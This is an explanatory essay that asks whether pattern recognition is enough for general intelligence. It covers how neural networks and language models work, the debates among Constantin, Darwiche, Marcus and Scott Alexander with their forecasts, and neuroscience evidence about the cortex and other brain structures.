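# Whether pattern recognition is enough for general intelligence

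## What pattern recognition is and what "enough" could mean

Pattern recognition is the mapping of an input to a category, prediction or response based on its similarity to examples learned earlier. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma on sight is doing this, and so is software that filters spam. General intelligence is the ability to handle the range of mental tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether such a system could reach general intelligence through pattern recognition alone. Some think it could, while others think a mind also needs something else, such as symbols, goals, lasting memory or a model of causes. They disagree partly about what networks can do and partly about what "enough"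 means, since people use the word in at least four ways.

### A network that labels digits

Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) opens with handwritten digits, as many courses do, because people recognize them easily but programmers find it very hard to write rules for recognizing them. A rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a stroke at the bottom right soon needs a great many exceptions. Michael Nielsen's *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, presents a 74-line program that learns the task from a large set of labelled examples.

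What goes in is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, which amounts to 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black). Those numbers feed a middle layer of 30 units, and the 30 units feed ten output units, one per digit. Every unit does the same small sum. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

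output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A weight therefore sets how much one input counts for or against whatever the unit responds to. If a pixel near the top has a large positive weight, ink there pushes the unit towards 1. The output unit with the highest value gives the label. Information moves only from pixels to label, through a fixed number of layers, and one such run is called a forward pass.

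Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first answers are worthless, and a cost function measures how worthless. For each training image it takes the ten outputs, subtracts the values they should have had (1 for the right digit, 0 for the other nine), squares the differences and adds them up; the cost is, up to a constant factor, the average over all the images. Calculus then gives the slope of the cost for every weight, meaning how fast the cost would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a step against its slope:

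new w = old w − η × (slope of the cost with respect to w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. Nielsen's program takes one step per ten images and goes through 50,000 images thirty times. It works with η at 3, but with η at 100 the same network stays at about 1,000 right answers in 10,000, no better than blind guessing. 3Blue1Brown says in *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* that once one has seen the procedure, machine "learning" feels less like science fiction and more like a calculus exercise.

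After one pass through the training images, the network labelled 9,129 of 10,000 test images correctly, and at its best it reached 95.42 percent. The test images came from 250 people whose handwriting was absent from the training set, so memorizing the training images would not have been enough. Bishop calls success on new cases generalization. Nielsen also tried a much cruder comparison, which measures how dark an image is and picks the digit whose average darkness is closest. It labelled 22.25 percent correctly. The hard part of judging "likeness to earlier examples" is therefore finding which features to compare. Training found them without anyone naming them, though the programmer chose the number of units and the cost function. Nielsen suggests that a middle unit might respond to one arc of a 0, with four such units covering the whole figure, but this is only a guess, since nothing in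 the procedure requires it.

### From digits to language models

A recogniser, meaning any system that does pattern recognition, can work on data other than images. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* uses "pattern recognition" narrowly, as another name for classification, where the output is one of a finite set of categories. A language model is a recogniser even in this narrow sense. Its categories are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and for any stretch of text it gives each token a probability of coming next. Developers also train it by gradient descent, on billions or trillions of examples, with a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next.

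Most current models are transformers, a network design in which a mechanism called attention lets the model use the most relevant other tokens when it processes each token. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes how these models generate text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the next token completes "thank you" or answers an exam question.

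A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes and then reads before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates its effect with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and explained how it fit each line. A model with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

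Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system tries things, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to use long chains of thought. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward in this training depends only on the final outcome, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

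### Perception, abilities and components

Pattern recognition is broader than perception, which is the recognition of what is there in sights, sounds and other sensory input, though people sometimes treat the two as synonyms. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) describes chess experts who look at a board and "see" the correct move, and treats this as the same kind of problem as perceiving anything else, even though the merit of a move isn't visible in the way the pieces are. A language model that has never received a pixel also recognises patterns. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) criticises current models for casting every problem as one of learning language patterns, a criticism unrelated to sight or hearing.

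A second, more damaging confusion is between components and abilities. A component is a distinct mechanism, while an ability is a kind of task that a system can do. Playing chess well is an ability. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had it largely because it could work through the consequences of enormous numbers of moves, whereas an expert who sees the right move at a glance has it through recognition. Because the same ability can rest on quite different components, we cannot tell from a win alone which ones the player used.

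The literature is loose about the difference between abilities and components. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide general intelligence into ten "core cognitive components", including mathematical ability, working memory and visual processing, but also call them "broad abilities". They are abilities, since the tests check what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer narrow tests because a system might pass broad ones by compensating for something it lacks, which is a sensible worry but applies to narrow tests too. The difference between abilities and components matters most in claims like "general intelligence needs planning". This is true almost by definition if it means that the system must be able to plan, but it is a hypothesis, and could be false, if it means that the system must contain a separate planner.

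### What counts as general intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a model in 2023, critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so.

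Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a generally intelligent system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Müller and Bostrom's older standard, one of several that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares, is a system that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Plumbing counts towards this older standard but falls mostly outside the first, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-based standards altogether, arguing that people are not truly general themselves, so a definition modelled on them cannot be general either. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of general intelligence, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026)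 reports that she pointed to coding skill on a par with that of the company's top engineers.

The definition at the start of this section, the range of mental tasks that people can handle, is closest to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It requires breadth and the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, so excelling at one thing does not meet it.

### Four readings of "enough"

A necessary condition for something is one it cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since a room can be full of air without anything burning. Barz, in *On the relation between Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition*, describes pattern recognition as a prerequisite for intelligence but says that intelligence goes far beyond it. Few people in the debate doubt that pattern recognition is necessary. They disagree about whether it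 is sufficient, which is what "enough" means here.

But sufficient given what? A claim of sufficiency always takes some things for granted, and here people take different things for granted. Rumelhart and colleagues supply a handy test case. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. Most people can, however, write one number above the other, see that a 6 goes under the right-hand column, write it, look again, and see what comes next. Four readings of "a recogniser is enough" come apart on this one sum:

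1. On the first reading, one pass from input to output through a trained recogniser can do everything that general intelligence requires. Example: it takes in 343 × 822 and puts out 281,946 at once, as the chess expert sees the move.
2. On the second reading, a recogniser is enough if it runs repeatedly and can read what it wrote before. Example: it writes the 6, reads the page, writes the next digit, and carries on to the bottom line.
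3. On the third reading, training a recogniser at scale forms the other components inside it, without anyone designing them. Example: a network that developers trained only to predict text turns out to contain a working procedure for carrying digits.
4. On the fourth reading, a recogniser is enough because it can build the missing components outside itself, as tools. Example: it writes a short program that multiplies, runs the program, and copies out the result.

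Using writing is much like using a tool, since paper is a tool too. The difference is that a recogniser using paper still does every step of the arithmetic and only stores the digits there, whereas a program does the arithmetic for it. It also matters who made the tool. Many AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps, use browsers, memory stores and other software that their developers attached. The fourth reading requires more, because the recogniser has to make what it lacks.

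Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether pattern recognition can multiply three-digit numbers, because one means in a single pass and the other means with pencil and paper. Rumelhart and colleagues use both senses within a page. They write that the pattern-matching apparatus cannot solve such a problem, and then show it solving one on paper, a glance at a time. Whether they think recognition is enough therefore depends on whether using pencil and paper counts as part of recognition. They list three human abilities, pattern matching, modelling the world and manipulating the environment, and suspect that the last is the crucial one for logic and science.

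The third reading can cause a subtler confusion. Suppose researchers find that a network trained only on text contains a mechanism that tries out moves and compares their results. Some people will say that training a recogniser was enough, and others that search was needed all along. Both would be right, because the first claim is about what people had to design and the second is about what the finished system contains. Sarah Constantin's *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017) identifies a related but real disagreement, over whether networks will work out how to represent objects "under the hood", with no human understanding of how. Anyone who thinks that intelligence needs concepts, and that existing methods will produce it, must expect this to happen. Constantin doubted that a robot learning to cross a room would come to represent chairs and tables along the way. Experiments can provide evidence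 on this question.

### Who has taken which side

The case for pattern recognition goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s, including David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed networks of simple units as a framework for human thought. Researchers who expect larger networks and more training to supply whatever is still missing later took up the case. On the other side, Marvin Minsky complained in *Logical vs. Analogical* that connectionist networks learned a bit but showed few signs of becoming smart, though he also said that symbolic programs had no common sense. Constantin, Barz and Roitblat have each since argued that something more is needed.

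## Arguments that something more is needed

People who think pattern recognition is not enough give different reasons. Some say networks have no concepts, or that they fit functions where a mind would reason with models. Others point to how many examples networks need, or to mistakes that nobody who understood the world would make. The main statements of these arguments date from 2016 to 2022, before reasoning models existed, so we can now check them against what has happened since.

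### Concepts and quantifiers

Constantin's argument begins with the difference between induction and deduction. Someone who knows of 999 mortal men can predict by induction that the thousandth is mortal too, and pattern recognisers are good at this. Deducing that Socrates is mortal from "all men are mortal" requires a quantifier, a phrase such as "for all" or "there exists" that makes a claim general. Predicate logic has quantifiers, but propositional logic has only "and", "or" and "not", so it can express that particular men are mortal but not that all men are.

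To attach a probability to "all men are mortal", we first have to say what the men are. Suppose the data are images of 64 × 64 pixels. A program can group the images that lie close to a stick figure, using the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers:

distance(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

Constantin calls such a cluster a percept. Now someone buys a better camera, and the images have 128 × 128 pixels. Each one is a list of 16,384 numbers instead of 4,096, and the formula can't even compare an old image with a new one. The men are still men, though. A concept, in Constantin's sense, survives this kind of change in the raw data, and she didn't think anyone knew how to give a machine one. Her argument then goes like this:

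1. General intelligence includes reasoning with quantifiers, and that takes concepts.
2. Nobody knows a coherent, general way to assign probabilities to quantified statements and update them, even with Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty explicitly as probabilities.
3. A neural network is a restricted kind of Bayesian model.
4. So nobody knows how to do it with neural networks either, and getting there will take a conceptual breakthrough, not just larger networks.

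The claim about restriction is fair enough. A fully Bayesian network would keep a probability for every possible setting of its weights and revise those probabilities as data came in:

P(weights | data) ∝ P(data | weights) × P(weights)

Ordinary training keeps a single setting of a network's weights, roughly the one that makes the data most probable. Constantin acknowledged that the restricted version might be easier to work with, and that networks can be much larger and faster than general Bayesian models.

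The weak step is the inference that training will not find what we do not understand. Programmers could not write down what makes a 9, but gradient descent found weights that recognise one. Constantin argued that image recognition works because researchers built what they knew about vision into convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, exploit the smoothness of natural images and borrow from the visual cortex. But Nielsen's 30-unit network has no such design, and it still read 95 percent of the digits. Constantin also compared the hope of getting intelligence "by accident" with drug discovery, where bigger screening programmes haven't reliably produced more drugs. However, a failed compound gives little hint of what to try next, whereas gradient descent computes a slope for every weight at every step.

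A reader who replied to Constantin soon afterwards objected that she had offered no direct evidence that networks lack concepts, only the observation that people can't write concepts down. The reader gave three examples of what we would expect to see if networks did learn concepts. Researchers working on DCGAN, an image generator, separately averaged the internal codes of faces with and without glasses, and could then add glasses to a new face by arithmetic on the codes. A related network, InfoGAN, learned a separate code for rotation from flat pictures of faces. OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, then found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

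These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks only store clusters of similar raw data, but they don't involve quantifiers. Another reader also objected that sentiment happens to help predict reviews, so it was luck that the unit was useful for anything else.

AI systems have since gained this ability. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Solving them requires reasoning with "for all" and "there exists". Constantin expected this to require an account of how concepts work, but researchers still haven't agreed on one. She was right on a narrower point. Some people had told her that strong AI could be built without even minor advances, such as a new network design, and she thought this very unlikely. The transformer and the reasoning model both came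 after she wrote.

### Functions and models

In 2017 the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche made a different argument, using the example of a balloon with a lever resting on top. Blowing an amount of air X into the balloon moves the lever to a position Y. After enough trials we can fit a function, Y = f(X), that predicts the lever's position well. But the function has no variable for pinching the balloon, so it can't predict what a pinch would do. Someone who knows the mechanism can work that out without having seen it happen.

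We could add inputs to the function for pinching, a leak and a weight on the lever, but each yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of combinations, so twenty of them give 2²⁰, or just over a million. Darwiche concluded that a fitted function handles the kinds of situation its data cover, while a model, which represents the mechanism, also handles new ones. He argued that because human intelligence has to handle new situations, fitting functions is not enough, and AI needs to combine functions with models.

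Darwiche conceded that every behaviour, intelligent or not, is some function from what a system senses to what it does, although there may be no limit on the function's size, because it may have to take in a whole life history. So the disagreement is about whether the functions that matter are small enough to store and evaluate quickly, and whether there are enough data to find them. Darwiche thought the successes up to 2017 had mostly shown which tasks were easy. Translation software succeeded partly because users had come to accept the gist of a French web page, whereas early researchers had wanted a machine that understood the text. He did not think AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, showed that neural networks were enough, because it combined two of them with search.

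Darwiche also thought that the tasks networks had mastered barely matched the abilities of many animals. That is no longer true, since networks can now write software and no animal can. His distinction between functions and models is still a stronger argument, but mainly against the first reading of "enough", in which one pass through the network must do everything. A small function applied many times can replace an enormous one applied once. For example, a table of all products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the schoolbook method needs only the times tables and a few rules. A language model can use the schoolbook method by writing out its steps.

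The fitted function may also contain a model. If the training data describe enough different balloons with enough different problems, the most compact way to predict them all may be to represent how balloons work. Deep learning researchers made a similar argument to Darwiche, saying that their networks learn representations and not just functions. He replied that the designers were merely engineering functions, since they kept whichever structure gave the right outputs. Designers do choose structures this way, but a structure that gives the right outputs can still be a model. Finding out whether it is one requires experiments on world models and causes.

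### How many examples it takes

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) discusses the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. DeepMind's network learned the game from the pixels and the score. After about 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional human tester who had played for about two hours. Later versions came close to the human score but still needed hundreds of hours of play. People can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without relearning the game.

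Lake and colleagues argued that people learn a new game faster than neural networks do because they already think in terms of objects, causes and goals. People use these concepts to build a model of the game, and need only a few minutes of play to fill in the details. Lake and colleagues concluded that machines will have to build such models too.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, wrote *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* at the end of 2017. In it, he defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. From that one sentence, you can tell whether you have any schmisters. Marcus argued that people do this by representing relationships between variables, as algebra does, and that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition.

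Both comparisons are unfair because the human starts out knowing more than the network. The Frostbite network began with random weights, while the human tester had lived for decades in a world of objects and had seen other games. A fairer comparison would use a network that has also already learned a great deal. OpenAI listed using an unfamiliar word in a sentence among the new abilities of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 does this through in-context learning, which means it picks up the task from the current input with no change to its weights. So a pretrained network can do something like the schmister task.

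However, the need for large amounts of data has only moved to the earlier training, where a language model reads far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently. This is good evidence that people learn in some way that networks don't, but much weaker evidence that networks can't learn the same things. Marcus himself wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. The argument is therefore strongest where data are scarce and earlier learning doesn't carry over.

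### What mistakes reveal

Marcus never said that deep learning was useless. He regarded it as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, one tool among several, and wanted other tools alongside it. His case rested on how it breaks:

1. Language models make silly mistakes about ordinary situations.
2. A system with a model of the world would not make them, so language models lack one.
3. More data and larger networks make the mistakes rarer without supplying the model.
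4. General intelligence needs such a model, so it needs something besides larger networks.

Some of the best early evidence came from small changes to familiar tasks. A program trained on the Atari game Breakout had seemed to discover that it could tunnel through a wall of bricks. A more efficient successor failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks on answering questions about passages. When they added a distracting sentence that would hardly have affected a reader who understood the passage, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent.

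The language model tests were less controlled. In January 2020 Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings of simple sentences to finish. It gave five as the total of two trophies and one more, and Creole as the language that someone who grew up in Mykonos would speak fluently. After GPT-3 followed, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a passage in which a character drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued it with the character's death. They had designed their questions to be hard and left out those the system had handled sensibly in an earlier trial, so the results show what kinds of mistakes GPT-3 could make but not how often it made them.

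### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. By his scoring in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), the model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that the earlier version of GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions with new wording, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of that. Alexander said that each time Marcus names something that supposedly takes real intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does it a year or two later.

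In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the answers had improved, but replied that what mattered was whether the general problems persisted, not whether the model still failed on particular strings of words. He saw no reason to think that it had gained "cognitive models of the world", and he offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day. Davis added a good statistical point. Alexander had retested only the questions the model had failed, so he could not have noticed whether the model had got worse on the others. If a model has a random 60 percent chance of getting any question right, it will get about 60 percent of its earlier mistakes right on a second try without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller gain, and the model now got some questions wrong that it had previously got right.

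Alexander turned down the bet because he too expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, but in his second reply he questioned what mistakes prove. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She scored 73 percent, and GPT-3 scored 63 percent. A five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that adults have, and on his account she runs the same processes less well. Adults make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating, and Uzbek peasants interviewed by the Soviet psychologist Luria declined to draw conclusions about bears and camels they had never seen. Alexander suspected that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds up layers until some of them work like logic, which would make a world model a deep kind of pattern-matching. He was about 50 percent confident in this.

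One child is enough to show that a mind that will become generally intelligent can fail these questions. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that people are also bad at arithmetic, but that building a machine that makes arithmetic errors wouldn't justify a claim to have built a general intelligence. This is a fair point about the standard for general intelligence in machines, but it doesn't support the inference Alexander was criticizing, that mistakes show a component is missing.

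In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus warned against reading too much into a few correct outputs, because many different mechanisms can produce the same answer. For the same reason, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a system lacks a world model. The system might have a patchy one, or have one and fail to use it. Tests that change one detail, like Jia and Liang's, are more informative because they show what the answer depends on.

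Steven Pinker, a psychologist and Marcus's former supervisor, thought something else was missing. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he argued that GPT-3 was superb at extrapolating text but was not set up to handle intentions, which human language is for expressing and perceiving. He said this was why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, but people now use its successors for both.

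### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Alexander ended with five forecasts, and Marcus answered each.

| Alexander's forecast | His odds | Marcus's answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old | 66% | "Deep learning based" is too vague and could include hybrids |
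| The first system that most people call generally intelligent descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | A half-symbolic hybrid might count as a descendant |
| It gets there without a shift to symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | Took the bet, with 80% on AI needing symbols |
| It gets there with no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | Took the bet, with 90% on needing a shift |

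The forecast of a significantly better model has come true. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as writing that GPT-6 Astra looks "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance.

The forecast about embarrassing errors runs until 2030. Later models answer Marcus's early examples correctly, and reasoning models do much better on such tasks because they can check their work, as *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points out. Odd failures still occur. *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints from the campaigning site The AI Downside, includes miscounted letters and a misidentified bird with anatomy invented to fit the mistake. Hulick (2026), in *These 5 quirks reveal how AI doesn’t think like we do*, traces such behaviour to differences between how people and machines learn and reason.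 Complaints don't give an error rate, so they can't show whether models make "few or no" embarrassing errors. Beating a ten-year-old looks like the easier half of the forecast, and Alexander's 66 percent now seems too low for that half.

A separate bet about pictures ended the same way. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five awkward scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. The best model at the time managed none, because it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later Alexander claimed to have won, but outside evaluators accepted only one scene. In January 2024 they accepted two. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got all five in June 2025, though it failed on a longer prompt with a fox, a newspaper and a raven. Marcus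 conceded that Alexander had won the bet, but not that the model had mastered combining parts into wholes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on Marcus's own prompt, which included a one-armed person and a bear with three heads. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Critics of Marcus see this as part of a pattern. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss whatever AI has just done and say they will be impressed only by the next thing. In Marcus's partial defence, he has made the same complaints about physical, temporal and causal reasoning since a 2019 book. But those complaints are so general that he could maintain them after almost any particular success. He once made a more specific commitment, to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was merely a bigger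 GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and say when to laugh. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and much else to their models, so nobody is likely to run that test.

Forecasts about the first generally intelligent system can't be settled until most people agree that one exists. Marcus doesn't think one does. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but no sign of general intelligence. He also finds GPT-6 Astra "extraordinarily vindicating" (quoted by gleem) because it explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive computations. But Alexander's forecast was about symbolic systems that people deliberately add. If Astra learned to write its symbols through training, Marcus was right that intelligence needs them, and Alexander was right that nobody had to add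 them.

Whether AI has already had a paradigm shift depends on what counts as one. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists chain of thought among the landmark discoveries, alongside the transformer. If it was the kind of shift he meant in 2022, the forecast he gave a 40 percent chance has already failed. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as the transformer was. Some researchers are already putting billions into world models, pure reinforcement learning and symbolic hybrids, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

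Alexander now argues that even if the critics are right, the missing idea may not be far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the longer we have waited for something, the longer we should expect to go on waiting. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of having no new one within *t* more years is

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 50 percent chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 50 percent chance within sixteen years and a 25 percent chance within about five. The rule uses no information about AI, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but critics who say that general intelligence needs a new idea still need a separate argument that finding it will take a long time.

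## Arguments that pattern recognition is enough

There are two main arguments that pattern recognition is enough for general intelligence. The first is based on the brain, the only system everyone agrees is generally intelligent. Some neuroscientists think its outer layer consists of one kind of pattern recogniser repeated many times. The second is based on prediction. To predict what people will write, a system has to handle whatever they write about, including arithmetic, gossip and murder mysteries, so a system that predicts well enough might gain the other abilities that general intelligence requires.

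### One procedure across the cortex

The cortex is a folded sheet of cells, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the brain and is central to seeing, speaking and planning. In 1957 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells in the touch area of a cat's cortex form narrow vertical columns, and that the cells in each column respond to the same kind of touch in the same place on the body. In a 1978 essay he proposed that the whole cortex repeats this unit. On his view, all areas of the cortex run the same procedure, and one handles vision and another hearing because of what each is connected to.

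Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that every patch of cortex stores sequences it has encountered and uses them to predict what comes next. Ray Kurzweil goes furthest in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), with what he calls the pattern recognition theory of mind. He estimates that the cortex has about 300 million recognisers of about 100 neurons each, arranged in a hierarchy. The lowest recognisers respond to strokes such as the crossbar of an A, the next to letters, then words, and those near the top to concepts such as irony. Signals also travel down the hierarchy. Once the recogniser for "apple" has received A, P, P and L, it makes the recogniser for E easier to trigger, so even a smudged E can trigger it.

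The best evidence that different parts of the cortex share a procedure comes from brains with unusual inputs. Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells in the hearing cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The researchers then taught ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they flashed a light where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. In people who have been blind from an early age, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex cause mistakes in reading Braille, which suggests that this area now helps process touch.

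So areas of cortex can take over each other's functions, at least if the change comes early, but that doesn't make them identical. The ferrets' rewired cortex was laid out in a less orderly way than normal visual cortex, and they saw less well with it. Motor cortex also lacks a clear version of one of the layers found elsewhere. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses many different elementary computations, not a single repeated one. Even if Mountcastle was right and one procedure is used throughout the cortex, we would still have to find out whether that procedure is pattern recognition, which Kurzweil mostly assumes.

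### The chimpanzee argument

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and the human brain is now about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hawkins and others argue that this period was too short for evolution to produce separate mechanisms for language, mathematics and engineering, but long enough to expand a mechanism that already worked. Algebra and software strengthen the argument because they are far too recent for humans to have evolved mechanisms specifically for them. If expanding an existing mechanism gave humans these abilities, expanding a neural network might produce them too.

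Cell counts give the argument some support. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what we would expect of a primate brain that size. By that measure, it is just an enlarged primate brain.

But the argument that evolution had too little time to produce a new design is weak. Six million years is about 240,000 human generations. The biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in about 360,000 generations. So 240,000 generations leaves room for a fair amount of rewiring, and a few changed genes can alter how a whole brain grows.

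In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and causes, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. The children's brains were already much larger than the chimpanzees', so size alone hadn't yet given them an advantage with objects. Their advantage was a way of learning from other people, which later gives them access to what others have worked out. That could come from a new mechanism, or from an old one with a different motivation.

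I think the most serious problem is simpler, though.

A chimpanzee has a memory for events, a system for choosing actions and many instincts. Evolution enlarged an ape brain that already had all of these, so the result is weak evidence of what enlarging a pattern recogniser alone would do.

### The rest of the brain

Several parts of the brain lie outside the cortex proper and are wired differently from it. The hippocampus helps to store new memories of events. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select actions, and learn from a chemical signal that tracks whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons in a very regular circuit and fine-tunes movement, among other things. Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the cerebellum learns from errors, the basal ganglia from rewards,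 and the cortex from regularities in its input.

This is good evidence that the brain runs more than one procedure, but weaker evidence that intelligence needs all of them. Surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and had been slow to learn to speak, but she lived a fairly normal life. A part of the brain with a different design may also turn out to recognise patterns. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus independently proposed that the large output cells of the cerebellum learn to recognise patterns in the signals that reach them.

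Another objection comes from brain imaging and applies more directly to language models. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that the brain areas that respond to language stay fairly quiet while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or hold things in memory. Other areas handle these tasks. Evidence from brain injuries is consistent with this. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men whose brain damage had left them unable to tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", and found that they could still do sums in which the order mattered, such as 11 − 52 and 52 − 11.

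Language and reasoning are separate abilities in people, and a machine could have the first without the second. But the language areas and most of the reasoning areas are all part of the cortex. If Mountcastle was right, they run the same procedure on different material, and brain imaging shows pattern recognisers that specialise in different tasks. Imaging can't show whether reasoning requires a different kind of mechanism.

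### Thinking as a chain of recognitions

Howard Margolis, a political scientist, tried to show how recognition could produce reasoning. In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) he argued that thinking is a chain in which a situation cues a familiar pattern, responding to the pattern changes the situation, and the changed situation cues another pattern. He held that logic works the same way, because at each step someone recognises that a rule they know fits the case. Margolis called this recognition "seeing-that" and distinguished it from "reasoning-why", the explanation people give of how they reached a judgment, often after they have reached it.

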